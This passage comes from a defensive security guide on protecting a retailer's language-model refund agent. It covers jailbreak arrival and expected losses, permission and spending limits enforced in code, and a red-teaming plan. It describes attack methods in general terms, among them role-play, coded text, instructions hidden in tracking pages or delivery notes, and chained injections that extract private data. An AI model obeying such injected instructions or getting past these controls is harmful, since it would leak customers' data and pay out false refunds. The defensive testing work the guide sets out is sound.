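The formula for the chance also assumes that jailbreaks arrive independently, which is doubtful because they often share components, so one new trick can produce many working attacks at once. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, all built from the same set of techniques. A classifier that learned to recognise one component might block many of the 448 together, so they should not be treated as separate arrivals. A model update can also let in several jailbreaks on the same day.

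Clustering doesn't change the average number of jailbreaks open, but it does change how they are spread over time. Suppose the retailer's 24 jailbreaks arrive in four batches of six, at random times, and each batch stays open for three weeks. The average number open is still 1.4, but the chance that any are open falls from 75% to 21%. The retailer has no open jailbreaks more of the time, but when a batch arrives, its staff must test and contain six techniques at once. If they can't keep up, repairs take longer and W rises.

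An arrival rate may not make sense for a weakly protected model, because an attacker who can make a new jailbreak whenever the old one fails doesn't have to wait for one to arrive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a person could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching online. An organisation using a model like that should plan as though a working jailbreak is always available. A low arrival rate is more plausible for the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, at least for requests about weapons and cyberattacks.

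### Expected loss for the retailer

An open jailbreak costs the retailer nothing until somebody uses it, so the expected loss depends on how often attackers use it while it is open. That frequency can change sharply when the technique becomes public, which happens 35 days after discovery in the retailer's timeline.

Suppose a jailbreak that releases refunds costs the retailer an average of $4 a day before publication and $100 a day afterwards. These invented averages include the many jailbreaks that nobody uses against the retailer. If a fix took 101 days and publication came after the first 35, the expected loss would be 35 × $4 plus 66 × $100, or $6,740.

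The calculation is different for customer data, because the retailer can't take back leaked records. Suppose a leak would cost $500,000 whenever it happened, and a second leak of the same records would add nothing. The daily chance of a first leak is 0.1% before publication and 1% afterwards. The expected loss is the chance that the records leak during the gap, multiplied by $500,000.

| Gap | Expected loss from refunds | Chance of a data leak | Expected loss from a data leak |
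|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 21 days | $84 | 2% | $10,400 |
| Middle: 101 days | $6,740 | 50% | $251,000 |
| Long: 365 days | $33,140 | 96% | $482,000 |

The middle gap is about five times as long as the short one, but its expected loss from refunds is 80 times as large, mostly because the short gap ends two weeks before the technique becomes public. The retailer would gain far more by confirming a fix on day 34 than by cutting a year-long gap to eleven months.

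Refund losses grow for as long as the jailbreak stays open, but much of the expected loss from a data leak comes early. The refund loss is five times as large for the long gap as for the middle one, while the expected loss from a leak is just under twice as large, because the chance of a leak has already reached about 50% by day 101. A late fix may therefore come after data that the retailer can't recover has already leaked.

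These figures are for one jailbreak of each kind. If there were 24 refund jailbreaks a year, each with the middle gap, the total would be about $162,000. That is probably too high, because several would be open at once and a customer who already has one way to get a false refund gains little from a second.

The retailer can also limit its loss without waiting for the developer. If it noticed the false refunds and switched off automatic approval five days after publication, its expected loss from that jailbreak would be $640, whether the developer's fix took 101 days or a year.

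## Limiting what a jailbroken model can do

If a relevant jailbreak is probably open on most days, the retailer needs an agent that can't do much damage when one works. OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises organisations to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

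To find the worst case, David C suggests treating any tool an attacker can talk a model into using as if the organisation had given it to the attacker directly. The retailer can therefore judge any control by asking whether it would still work if an attacker dictated every word the model wrote.

The retailer's agent has four tools:

| Tool | As first built | After the retailer restricts it |
|---|---|---|
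| Look up an order | Any order number | Only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Issue a refund | Any order from the past 90 days, up to the price paid | Only the logged-in customer's orders, one refund per order, with limits on the amount |
| Open a parcel-tracking page | Any web address | Only the courier's tracking service |
| Send an email | Any address | Only the customer's registered address |

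A jailbreak can do harm through what the model says, what data it reads and what actions it takes. These restrictions limit the data and actions but do little about what the model says in the chat window.

### What the model says

Harmful text is hard to stop with fixed rules because it can take almost any form. A rule can block an answer containing digits in the format of a card number, but it will miss the same number spelled out in words. Classifiers run by the developer cover more forms of harmful text but can also fail. Only a system that chooses from prewritten answers gives complete control over the wording, and it loses most of the benefit of a language model.

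The retailer can still keep the model from writing the most important statements. When a refund goes through, the refund software can write the confirmation, with the correct amount and date. A jailbroken agent could promise a customer $500 in the chat, but it couldn't produce an official confirmation.

The system prompt shouldn't contain passwords or the retailer's other secrets, since users may get the model to reveal the prompt. Programs that receive the model's answers should check them as carefully as they would text from a stranger. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists improper handling of output among the ten risks.

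Even an agent that can only answer questions can cost the retailer money, because the retailer pays for each answer and an attacker can ask for thousands. OWASP calls this risk unbounded consumption and moved it from tenth to sixth in its ranking in 2026. OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one source can make in a given period.

### What data it can read

The retailer may use the system prompt to restrict the agent to discussing the customer's own orders, but a jailbreak can make the model ignore that instruction. A safer design has the login system send the customer's identity directly to the lookup tool, which returns only that customer's orders. The model never supplies the identity, so an attacker can't make it supply a false one. A customer who jailbreaks the agent sees only what was already on their own account page.

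The tool has to make this check every time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five other cyber-security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical example similar to the retailer's. A company gives its customer-support agent broad access at start-up, and the system keeps relying on that first decision. An attacker takes over an outside supplier's scheduling component and uses the agent to reach account functions that should need a fresh check. Because the company hasn't properly separated its agents, the attacker then reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds.

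Defending against prompt injection requires another control. The lookup tool correctly lets the agent read the order of the customer it is helping, but an attacker could hide instructions on a tracking page telling the agent to send the order details elsewhere.

David C recommends a rule from a discussion on X: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The retailer could follow it by giving the tracking page to a separate agent that can't see orders or send email. Ordinary software would accept only a delivery date from that agent and pass it to the main one. The main agent would be somewhat less flexible, because it could no longer answer questions about anything else on the page. The Record reports that the proposal's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

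Limits on outgoing connections protect the data if the agent has already read the hostile text. Restricting the tracking tool to one website isn't quite enough, because a request for a web page can carry data in its address. The retailer's software should build the address from the parcel number, without using any text from the model. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommended a strict list of permitted network destinations, with all traffic going through a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Their document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but it says the practices may also apply to those deploying them. US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI.

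Some agents need wide access to do their job, but a rate limit can still reduce how much they leak. If the retailer's staff use an agent that can look up any customer, a limit of 50 orders an hour would restrict a leak to 400 orders in an eight-hour day, when it could otherwise expose every record.

### What actions it can take

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends starting an agent with no permissions and adding only those its task needs. It warns against an "everything agent" with many tools and loosely defined duties. It says an agent should have its own identity, separate from the user's, so the organisation can tell who did what and withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others.

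The retailer can limit the agent to a short list of actions. The agent can refund an order to the card that paid for it, but it can't choose another card, change a delivery address or raise its own limits. The retailer can also hold each refund for a day before sending the money. Honest customers would wait a day longer, but staff would have time to cancel false refunds.

Limits on amounts, staff approval and logs complete the set, but these controls differ in how well they survive a jailbreak.

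| Control | If an attacker dictates everything the model writes |
|---|---|
| Permission check inside the tool | Holds |
| List of allowed actions or network destinations | Holds |
| Spending limit or rate limit | Holds |
| Logs the agent can't change | Hold, but only record the damage |
| Human approval | Holds if the reviewer checks independent evidence and refuses false requests |
| Fixed-rule check on output | Stops exact patterns, misses disguised ones |
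| Second language model used as a filter | May fail to the same attack |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Fails |

The controls marked "holds" run in ordinary software that gives the same result whatever prompt the model received. That software can still contain mistakes, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit them frequently.

A second language model is a useful extra check, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends using one to compare new tasks with the organisation's policy before the agent carries them out. But the second model also reads text that an attacker may have written. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by the security company Mend.io, argues that a checker from the same model family shares the first model's blind spots. Mend.io sells independent checking, but arithmetic supports the concern. Two filters that each miss 10% of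 attacks together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

Logs need protection because an attacker may try to erase them. In another of the Directorate's examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Directorate recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs. David C advises recording failed tool calls too, because attackers usually have to refine their approach and the early failures can reveal the attack.

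NIST takes a similar view of permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, in its October 2026 principles, NIST calls guardrails alone "insufficient" and separates what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents as a proposed subject for detailed controls, but the project page had no draft for them in October 2026, so the retailer will have to work out its own limits for now.

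### The largest possible loss

The retailer can calculate the most that false refunds could cost it in a day. Suppose customers have placed $9 million of orders in the past 90 days across 50,000 accounts, and the largest account has 30 orders of $400 each. The refund tool as first built will return the full price of every order. That one account could get $12,000 in a day, and if every account used the jailbreak, the retailer could lose all $9 million.

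The retailer then writes four limits into the refund tool's code:

- The agent can refund at most $200 on an order, and only once.
- An account can receive at most $300 a day.
- Staff must approve any refund that takes an account's total for the day above $50.
- All accounts together can receive at most $10,000 a day, including refunds that staff approve.

| Limits in force | Largest daily loss from one account | Largest daily loss from all accounts |
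|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $12,000 | $9 million |
| Add the $200 cap | $6,000 | About $9 million |
| Add the $300 account limit | $300 | About $9 million |
| Add approval above $50, with staff refusing every false claim | $50 | $2.5 million |
| Add the $10,000 overall limit | $50 | $10,000 |
| All four limits, with staff approving everything | $300 | $10,000 |

The cap and the account limit greatly reduce the loss from the largest account but barely change the total, because the average account has only $180 of orders to refund. A published jailbreak could reach thousands of accounts, so the retailer needs the overall limit as well.

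The approval rule works only because it applies to the day's total. If it applied to each refund separately, an attacker could claim six refunds of $50 and reach the $300 limit without anyone checking. The tool also has to reserve each amount as soon as a request arrives, or several simultaneous requests could all pass before the total changed.

Losses can still add up over a gap when there is a daily limit. With a limit of $10,000 a day, the retailer could lose just over $1 million during the 101-day gap in its timeline. This worst case is far above the expected loss of $6,740 for the same gap, but it shows why the limit needs an alarm. If genuine refunds through the agent normally came to $6,000 a day, the software could alert staff when the day's total reached $8,000, and they could switch off automatic refunds until they knew the cause.

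### What the controls cost

A tight overall limit can hurt honest customers. On an unusually busy day, genuine refunds might reach the $10,000 limit, and the rest would have to wait. An attacker could also use up the limit to stop everyone else's refunds.

Approval takes staff time. If the agent handles 200 genuine refunds a day and the $50 threshold sends 40 of them to staff, reviewing them at three minutes each takes two hours a day, or about $18,000 a year at $25 an hour. Reviewing all 200 would take ten hours a day and cost about $91,000 a year, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent. Customers who ask at night would also have to wait until morning.

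Reviewers may eventually approve every request without reading it. If one of the 280 requests they receive each week contains a false claim, a reviewer who does this is right 279 times. Lowering the threshold adds genuine requests and makes this habit more likely.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of false claims. An attacker who can keep trying has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of getting at least one of ten claims through. If the first refusal instead blocks the account from further refunds until someone investigates, an average of about 0.7 false claims get through before the block. The retailer should therefore treat a refusal as a warning about the whole account.

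Reviewers also need to see the order and delivery records. If they see only the agent's summary, a jailbroken agent can invent a lost parcel and the reviewers have no way to know. The retailer can test the approval step by occasionally adding known false claims to the queue and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

The model shouldn't decide when a request needs approval, because an attacker could persuade it that none is necessary. Microsoft recommends specifying in code when approval is required, and the Australian Signals Directorate leaves that decision to the people who design or run the system. The Directorate also warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Spending and rate limits therefore have to take effect automatically.

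### How far to trust the model

Many organisations use a model only for conversation, and they can reasonably rely on the developer's safeguards. Kumari points out that jailbreaking a basic chatbot may produce forbidden content but doesn't by itself mean that anyone has hacked the company or stolen its data. The person who sees the content is usually the one who jailbroke the chatbot. The developer also sees attacks across all its customers, while a small company that adds its own filter has to maintain it and deal with more false refusals.

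OWASP's incident data gives this view some support. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. It ranks first because of votes by security practitioners, which Mend.io says carried 75% of the weight, with data from 6,639 real incidents making up the rest. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach public databases because teams work hard to stop injection. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the danger.

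Others argue that organisations should treat every model as untrusted. Microsoft calls this "zero trust" and recommends it to companies. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, says in OWASP (2026) that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". Limits outside the model keep working even if the developer leaves a jailbreak unfixed or changes the model's safeguards.

These limits also protect against ordinary mistakes. Misinformation rose two places in OWASP's list because it ranked much higher in the incident records than it did among practitioners. If the retailer's agent misreads the refund policy and starts paying customers too much, the $10,000 limit works just as well as it would against an attacker. For an organisation that doubts it will be attacked, this is probably the best reason to set such limits.

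The two positions conflict less once we know what the model can access. Suppose the retailer also runs a chatbot that suggests presents from its public catalogue. It has no private data or tools, and no other software acts on its answers. There is no access or action to restrict, so the developer's safeguards and a limit on usage are probably enough. This assumes the safeguards are effective, and the weaker models in FAR.AI's comparison lacked effective ones. It also doesn't apply where a chatbot's answers alone can do serious harm, such as when it is for children or gives medical advice.

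The refund agent should be treated as untrusted because it can spend money and read personal data. The same applies to any model that reads text from strangers and has access to something valuable, even if its users are trustworthy employees.

For some tasks, the remaining risk is too high even with these controls. David C says that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system's security can't tolerate that risk. The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, advice it repeated in August 2026. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which suggests that it expects some agents to be used for tasks that could involve them, though a strict reading of its advice might rule out even the retailer's agent because it handles customers' addresses. An agent that has access to one customer's order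 and can pay out $50 without approval fits the advice much better than one that has access to every order and can refund any of them in full.

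## Which adversarial tests a deploying organisation should run

The developer can't check whether the limits on the retailer's agent work, because it doesn't know the refund policy, has never seen the order database and couldn't tell a false refund from a genuine one. The retailer therefore needs to do its own red-teaming, attacking the agent as a dishonest customer or an outsider might.

### Dividing the work with the developer

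The developer is better placed to test whether a model will help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, because it has access to specialists in those subjects and can see its classifiers' outputs. The retailer would gain little from repeating those tests and should concentrate on what it added to the model: its instructions, data, tools, users and rules.

| Question | Who should test it |
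|---|---|
| Will the model help with weapons or serious cyberattacks? | Developer |
| Are the developer's latest classifiers running on the cloud company's service? | Cloud company, which should confirm it to the retailer |
| Can a customer persuade the agent to break the refund policy? | Retailer |
| Can text in an order or on a tracking page take control of the agent? | Developer for the model in general, retailer for its own data and tools |
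| Do the tools refuse requests outside their limits? | Retailer |
| Do staff notice false refund claims? | Retailer |

Microsoft's AI red team has worked mostly on products built around a model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team has learned since 2021. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 24% of the products were models and the rest were applications, features, plugins and assistants.

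OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides testing into four phases. The model phase covers the training process and the model's resistance to attack, which customers of a hosted model mostly have to leave to the developer. The retailer can do the other three: implementation (its system prompt, filters and stored documents), system (the surrounding software) and runtime (how people, agents and business processes interact with the model). An organisation that runs an open-weight model has to do more of the model-phase testing itself.

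An organisation with several AI systems also has to decide which to test first. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends listing them all, rating each by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact, and giving each an owner. The retailer would test the refund agent before the chatbot that suggests presents.

### Choosing what to test

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm an attack could cause and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The retailer should describe each unacceptable outcome so precisely that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. It might list five:

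- The agent shows one customer's order or address to another.
- The agent pays a refund that the policy forbids.
- The agent sends customer data to an outside address or website.
- The agent makes a promise that the retailer may have to honour.
- The agent gives a customer abusive or dangerous text.

Engineers may not think of every test the organisation should run. Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming* gives the example of Air Canada, which was legally liable for advice that its chatbot gave a customer. Lawyers and customer-service staff should therefore help write the list of tests.

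Some tests should imitate honest customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for an ordinary user to trigger harmful content by accident than for an attacker to do so deliberately. For example, a test could check that a customer who mistypes an order number doesn't receive a stranger's address.

The next step is to list every route by which text reaches the model. Besides the chat window, the retailer's agent reads the courier's tracking page, the text customers typed into their orders, and error messages from its tools, which may repeat a customer's text. Each route needs its own tests. In one Microsoft test, a model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the instructions were in an image. If the retailer later lets customers upload photographs of damaged goods, it will have to test those too.

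The retailer can then choose which families of published attacks to test. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends collecting known attacks from public repositories or testing tools and adapting them to the system. A reasonable set would include role-play, coded text, false claims of authority, long conversations, other languages and instructions hidden in documents.

Long conversations need separate tests because, as OWASP warns, a safeguard can hold on the first turn and fail by the tenth.

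The retailer should test the languages its customers use and at least one other that the model understands, because the attacker chooses the language. Microsoft did the safety training for its Phi-3.5 models only in English, yet their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues say languages with less text available need further study, and Sangfor's trouble with such a language is another reason to test them.

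Some attack families may be irrelevant to a weak model. For example, if a small model can't read a particular code, testing attacks written in it wastes time. A more capable replacement may understand the code, so the retailer would need to restore those tests when it upgraded.

Testing an agent only with published attacks can make it look safer than it is. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment by CAISI, which is part of NIST, on an agent using a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave the agent ordinary office tasks and hid malicious instructions in the data it read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Working with UK AISI, they then developed new attacks against that model on some of the tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also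 worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging systems. The model is too old for these percentages to describe current agents, but the difference is a good reason to adapt attacks to the agent before trusting a low success rate.

Five outcomes, four routes and six attack families make 120 combinations. Some are impossible, since an attacker can't hold a long conversation through a tracking page. The retailer could start with the two most damaging outcomes, which leaves at most 48 combinations, and keep a list of those it hasn't tested. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings to report.

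### Attacking the complete system

OWASP advises sending attacks through the same interface customers use, so that the same filters apply. The model version, system prompt, tools and permissions should also match those in the live product. The retailer needs a copy of its system with invented customers and simulated payments, so that a successful attack exposes no real customer data and loses no real money.

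The copy should also access the model through the same cloud provider, because the provider may get a new classifier later than the developer's own platform does.

Before attacking, the testers should check that the system handles ordinary requests and that its controls work normally. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control was already broken. Repeating the ordinary requests after adding a defence shows whether it has started to block honest customers.

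When testing an agent with hidden instructions, the tester has to confirm that they reached the model. For example, the tester can place an order, type the test text into the delivery notes and check the log to confirm that the agent read it. If an earlier step had removed the notes, the agent's good behaviour would not show that it can resist hidden instructions.

Detecting what an attack did is often easier than judging what the model wrote. The retailer can invent a customer whose address appears nowhere else, then have a program search every answer, email and web request for that address. OWASP says that when a model can trigger actions, checking for the effects is usually more reliable than scanning its text. A program can't check every outcome this way. People may have to decide, for example, whether a vague promise in the chat would bind the retailer.

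The retailer also needs to test each request with and without the attack technique, as MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, recommends. If the agent pays a false claim when the customer simply asks, the fault is in its instructions or refund rules. If it pays only when the customer adds role-play, the retailer has found a jailbreak.

A skilled attacker may combine several weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, testers injected prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions. They used another injection to produce a script that ran those functions, then executed the script to extract private user data. The three weaknesses might each have looked minor if tested separately.

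### Testing the controls without the model

The retailer also has to test what happens if an attacker already controls the model. According to SC Media, OWASP advises treating the model during testing as an untrusted user who might lie or try to gain more access. The quickest way to do this is to send forbidden requests directly to the tools, without going through the model.

A test program could use the refund tool to request $201 on one order, a second refund on the same order, or a refund on another customer's order. It could also try to send an email to an unregistered address with the email tool and open a different website with the tracking tool. It should send several refund requests at the same moment to check that together they can't exceed the daily limits. The tools should reject every request that breaks a limit.

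These tests are cheap to run and give clear results, and they check the limits that should hold even against undiscovered jailbreaks. If the retailer has time for only one kind of test before launch, it should choose this one.

The software around the model may have flaws unrelated to AI. Microsoft's testers found that an AI video-processing service used an outdated component that could have let someone reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. Prompt testing would not have found this flaw, so the retailer still needs a conventional security test of its website, databases and tools.

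### Private tests and regression tests

If the same tests guide every repair, the agent will gradually get good at passing those tests. The engineer who writes the system prompt may add a rule for each known attack, and the developer may train its classifiers on publicly circulating prompts. The retailer should therefore keep some tests hidden from the people who build the agent, much as CAISI held back some tasks, and use those tests only to decide whether a version is ready.

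A private test loses much of its value once the engineers see it. If it exposes a fault, the retailer should give it to the engineers, move it to the regression set and write a replacement. The tests also pass through the developer's servers, so the retailer should check whether its contract lets the developer train on that traffic.

Every successful attack should become a regression test. The retailer needs to save the full conversation, any planted document, the date, the versions of the model and system prompt, the tools' permissions and what happened. It should also save several rewordings of the attack, in case a fix blocks only the original wording.

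### What people, programs and outside firms find

*AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares choosing tools for AI testing to choosing tools for testing a bank's security. Lockpicks help test the locks but could make employees suspicious if the tester also wants to talk his way in. A team that chooses its tools before setting its priorities may miss the vulnerabilities that matter and give the bank a false sense of security.

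The retailer could use two free programs, PyRIT and garak. PyRIT, which Microsoft created, can rewrite an attack in many forms, carry on a conversation with the target and score its answers. garak is more like a scanner. *Open Source LLM Red Team Frameworks Compared 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Future AGI, says that garak sends fixed tests for known weaknesses, each paired with a way to detect failure, whereas PyRIT can adapt its attacks when the model refuses.

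| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own staff | Broken refund rules and attacks that combine several weaknesses | Rare failures, unfamiliar techniques and mistakes in their own assumptions |
| garak | Known weaknesses, checked the same way each time | Attacks that adapt, and breaches of the retailer's own rules unless staff add tests for them |
| PyRIT | Variations on an attack, including long conversations | Harm that its scoring method doesn't recognise |
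| An outside firm | Techniques from other work and faults that staff overlook | Rules nobody explained to it and faults that appear after it leaves |

Automated scoring is a weak point because another language model often does it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this worked for simple judgements, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but was less reliable in specialised subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity. MLCommons warns that good overall accuracy can hide a scorer's failure on one kind of attack. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each kind of attack, including some that the scorer marked as safe.

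Programs for testing agents are also incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* says PyRIT supports tests of tool misuse and of false information planted in an agent's memory, but identifies gaps in automated testing of autonomous systems. The retailer will probably have to write its own checks for wrongful refunds.

Outside testers are useful partly because they try things that staff wouldn't. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. A firm hired for two weeks can't match that effort, so the retailer shouldn't treat a clean report as proof that the agent is safe. The retailer should give the firm the refund rules and a list of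 the agent's tools, or the firm may spend much of its time discovering what staff could have told it.

### When to repeat the tests

OWASP says to run the tests regularly and at least before deployment, which leaves the organisation to choose the interval. The schedule below is a judgement about what would suit the retailer.

| Occasion | What to test |
|---|---|
| Launch | Everything, including an attack by an outside firm |
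| New tool, data source or type of input | The new tool's limits, all suitable attacks through the new route and the regression set |
| New model version or changed instructions | Regression set, private tests and ordinary requests |
| Newly published technique | A version aimed at refunds and customer data, within two working days |
| Every week | Direct tool calls, a short regression set and ordinary requests |
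| Every three months | New attacks by staff and replacements for used private tests |
| Every year | Another attack by an outside firm |

The weekly test is necessary even if the retailer has changed nothing, because the developer or cloud company can still change the classifiers around a pinned model version. Such a change could block honest customers or let an old attack through.

When a jailbreak is published, the retailer should quickly test it on its own agent. If a published refund jailbreak costs the retailer an average of $100 a day, waiting two weeks to find out whether it works on the agent costs $1,400. The retailer should also test techniques reported against other developers' models. In the competition data that NIST describes, attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

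### Permission and dangerous output

These tests may breach usage policies, so the retailer should read the developer's and the cloud company's policies, then ask both companies for written permission. Each request should give the account, the dates, the kinds of attack and the name of any outside firm. Running the tests from a separate account reduces the risk that the developer will cut off the live agent after mistaking a test for a real attack, but the retailer should ask whether a ban on one account could affect the other.

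OWASP's red-teaming guide says planning should also cover logging, reporting, secure communication, what happens to the data afterwards and "deconfliction", which means making sure the retailer's own security staff can tell a test from a real attack.

Most of the retailer's tests need not produce anything dangerous. If someone publishes a jailbreak that gets a model to write malware, the retailer can test whether the same technique gets its own system to approve a false refund, which is what matters to the retailer. The test doesn't show whether the developer's classifiers would have blocked the malware, but the developer should be testing that.

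If a test does produce dangerous instructions, the tester should stop, keep one copy in a restricted place and report it to the developer. Nobody should paste the answer into an ordinary support ticket or group chat. The retailer should protect working jailbreaks the same way and set a date for deleting any dangerous answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend letting testers step away from disturbing material and giving them mental-health support.

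### Where the guidance differs

Microsoft's lessons and OWASP's procedure overlap a good deal but start in different places. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft begin with the harm. OWASP also sets objectives first, but its detailed procedure for prompt injection begins with known attacks and adapts them later. MLCommons begins with a classification of attacks by how they work, so that testers can show what they covered. The retailer should begin with the harm, because few public attack collections will mention its refund policy, and then use a classification to look for gaps in its tests.

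MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, offers one such classification in its ATLAS catalogue, which gives common names to methods of attacking AI systems. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks says in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and adds a label to each showing whether it is feasible in research, has been demonstrated on a realistic system, or has been used in a real incident.

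Those labels could help the retailer choose what to test first, but OWASP advises assuming that attackers already know every attack in the test set. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that real attackers tend to prefer simple methods because they need few resources and often work. For small refunds, the retailer can reasonably start with simple attacks that criminals have used, since few people would spend weeks trying to steal $50. Customer records are worth more to a thief, so tests for data leaks should include new and carefully adapted attacks.

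MLCommons wants tests that another organisation can reproduce exactly, while NIST wants tests that keep changing as attacks do. The retailer needs both kinds, a fixed regression set to compare versions and new attacks to find faults that the fixed set misses. MLCommons' method covers only single-message attacks, so it can't replace OWASP's tests of long conversations.

OWASP's documents don't always use the same terms. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, a later OWASP guide divides testing into application, model, data and infrastructure layers, which don't match the four phases of the red-teaming guide. OWASP's advice on attacking agents uses four other layers: the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure and communication between agents. Two firms could therefore promise to test "all four layers" and run different tests, so the retailer's contract should list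 each test.

| Source | Most useful to the retailer for | What it leaves the retailer to settle |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | A procedure from choosing attacks to retesting fixes | How often to test and how much risk to accept |
| NIST | Evidence that adapted attacks find more faults | Which attacks to adapt for refunds |
| MITRE | Common names for attacks and evidence of their use | Which techniques matter to its agent |
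| MLCommons | Checking coverage of single-message jailbreaks | Tests of long conversations and tools |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Starting from harm and testing whole products | Its own list of harms and the limits on them |

None of this guidance gives the retailer a ready-made pass mark. MLCommons says its publication is not a benchmark release, and under OWASP's procedure a test fails if the organisation can't accept the harm given how likely the attack is. Official advice on agents was also unfinished in early 2026, when CAISI requested examples and recommendations that could inform technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026).

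There is also little evidence on how much this testing reduces losses. Microsoft's lessons come from long experience, but Bullwinkel and colleagues present case studies rather than comparing tested products with similar untested ones. The case for testing the tools directly is stronger, because these tests can reveal obvious faults, such as a tool paying $201 when its limit is $200.

### A test plan for the refund agent

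The retailer's plan could fit on one page. The head of security runs it. Before testing starts, the customer-service manager agrees the limits on failures, and the developer and the cloud company give written permission. Testers use a copy of the live agent with 50 invented customers and no real payments. They stop at once if a test reaches real data or money, or produces dangerous instructions.

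| Test | It fails if | Who runs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds and order questions | The agent mishandles more than the agreed share | Program | Weekly and after every change |
| Forbidden requests sent directly to each tool | Any request succeeds | Program | Weekly and after every change |
| Attempts to talk the agent into a false refund, including long conversations and other languages | Wrongful refunds exceed the agreed rate | Staff, with PyRIT | Launch, new model or new instructions |
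| Hidden instructions in delivery notes and on a copy of the tracking page | An invented customer's address leaves the system, or the agent takes an action the customer didn't request | Staff, then a program repeats them | Launch, new data source or new model |
| Attempts to obtain promises or abusive text | Bad answers exceed the agreed rate | Program, with staff checking a sample | Launch, new model or new instructions |
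| Urgent but false claims in the approval queue | Reviewers approve more than the agreed share | Customer-service manager | Every three months |
| Private tests | Any result exceeds its limit | Someone who didn't build the agent | Before each new version goes live |
| Regression tests | An old fault returns above its limit | Program | Weekly, after every change and after a relevant publication |
| Open-ended attack | The firm causes any of the five unacceptable outcomes | Outside firm | Launch and every year |

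If a forbidden tool request succeeds or an invented customer's address leaves the system, the retailer doesn't launch until it has fixed the fault and repeated the test. If the agent is already live, staff switch off the affected tool. For any other failure, the head of security either orders a repair or records in writing why the retailer accepts the risk and when it will review that decision.

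## How many attempts to run and how to read the results

Several tests in the retailer's plan depend on an agreed failure rate. Before agreeing one, the retailer has to decide what to count, because a single test can produce three very different attack success rates.

Suppose staff try 40 attacks on the refund agent, 50 times each. Thirty-six never work, three work once each, and one works 17 times.

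| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 20 successes in 2,000 attempts | 1% |
| Per attack | 4 of 40 attacks worked at least once | 10% |
| Per determined attacker | Five attempts with the best attack, which works 34% of the time | 87% |

The per-attempt rate helps to estimate losses from people who try once and give up, and engineers can use the per-attack rate to work out how many faults they have to repair. But anyone who discovers the best attack, or reads about it online, has no reason to use the other 39.

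Researchers sometimes compare success rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The study took the best of 392 answers to each request for the first method, but only one answer for the second. A method that succeeds on 1% of attempts would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so we can't tell from the two figures which method is better.

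### When an attacker keeps trying

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

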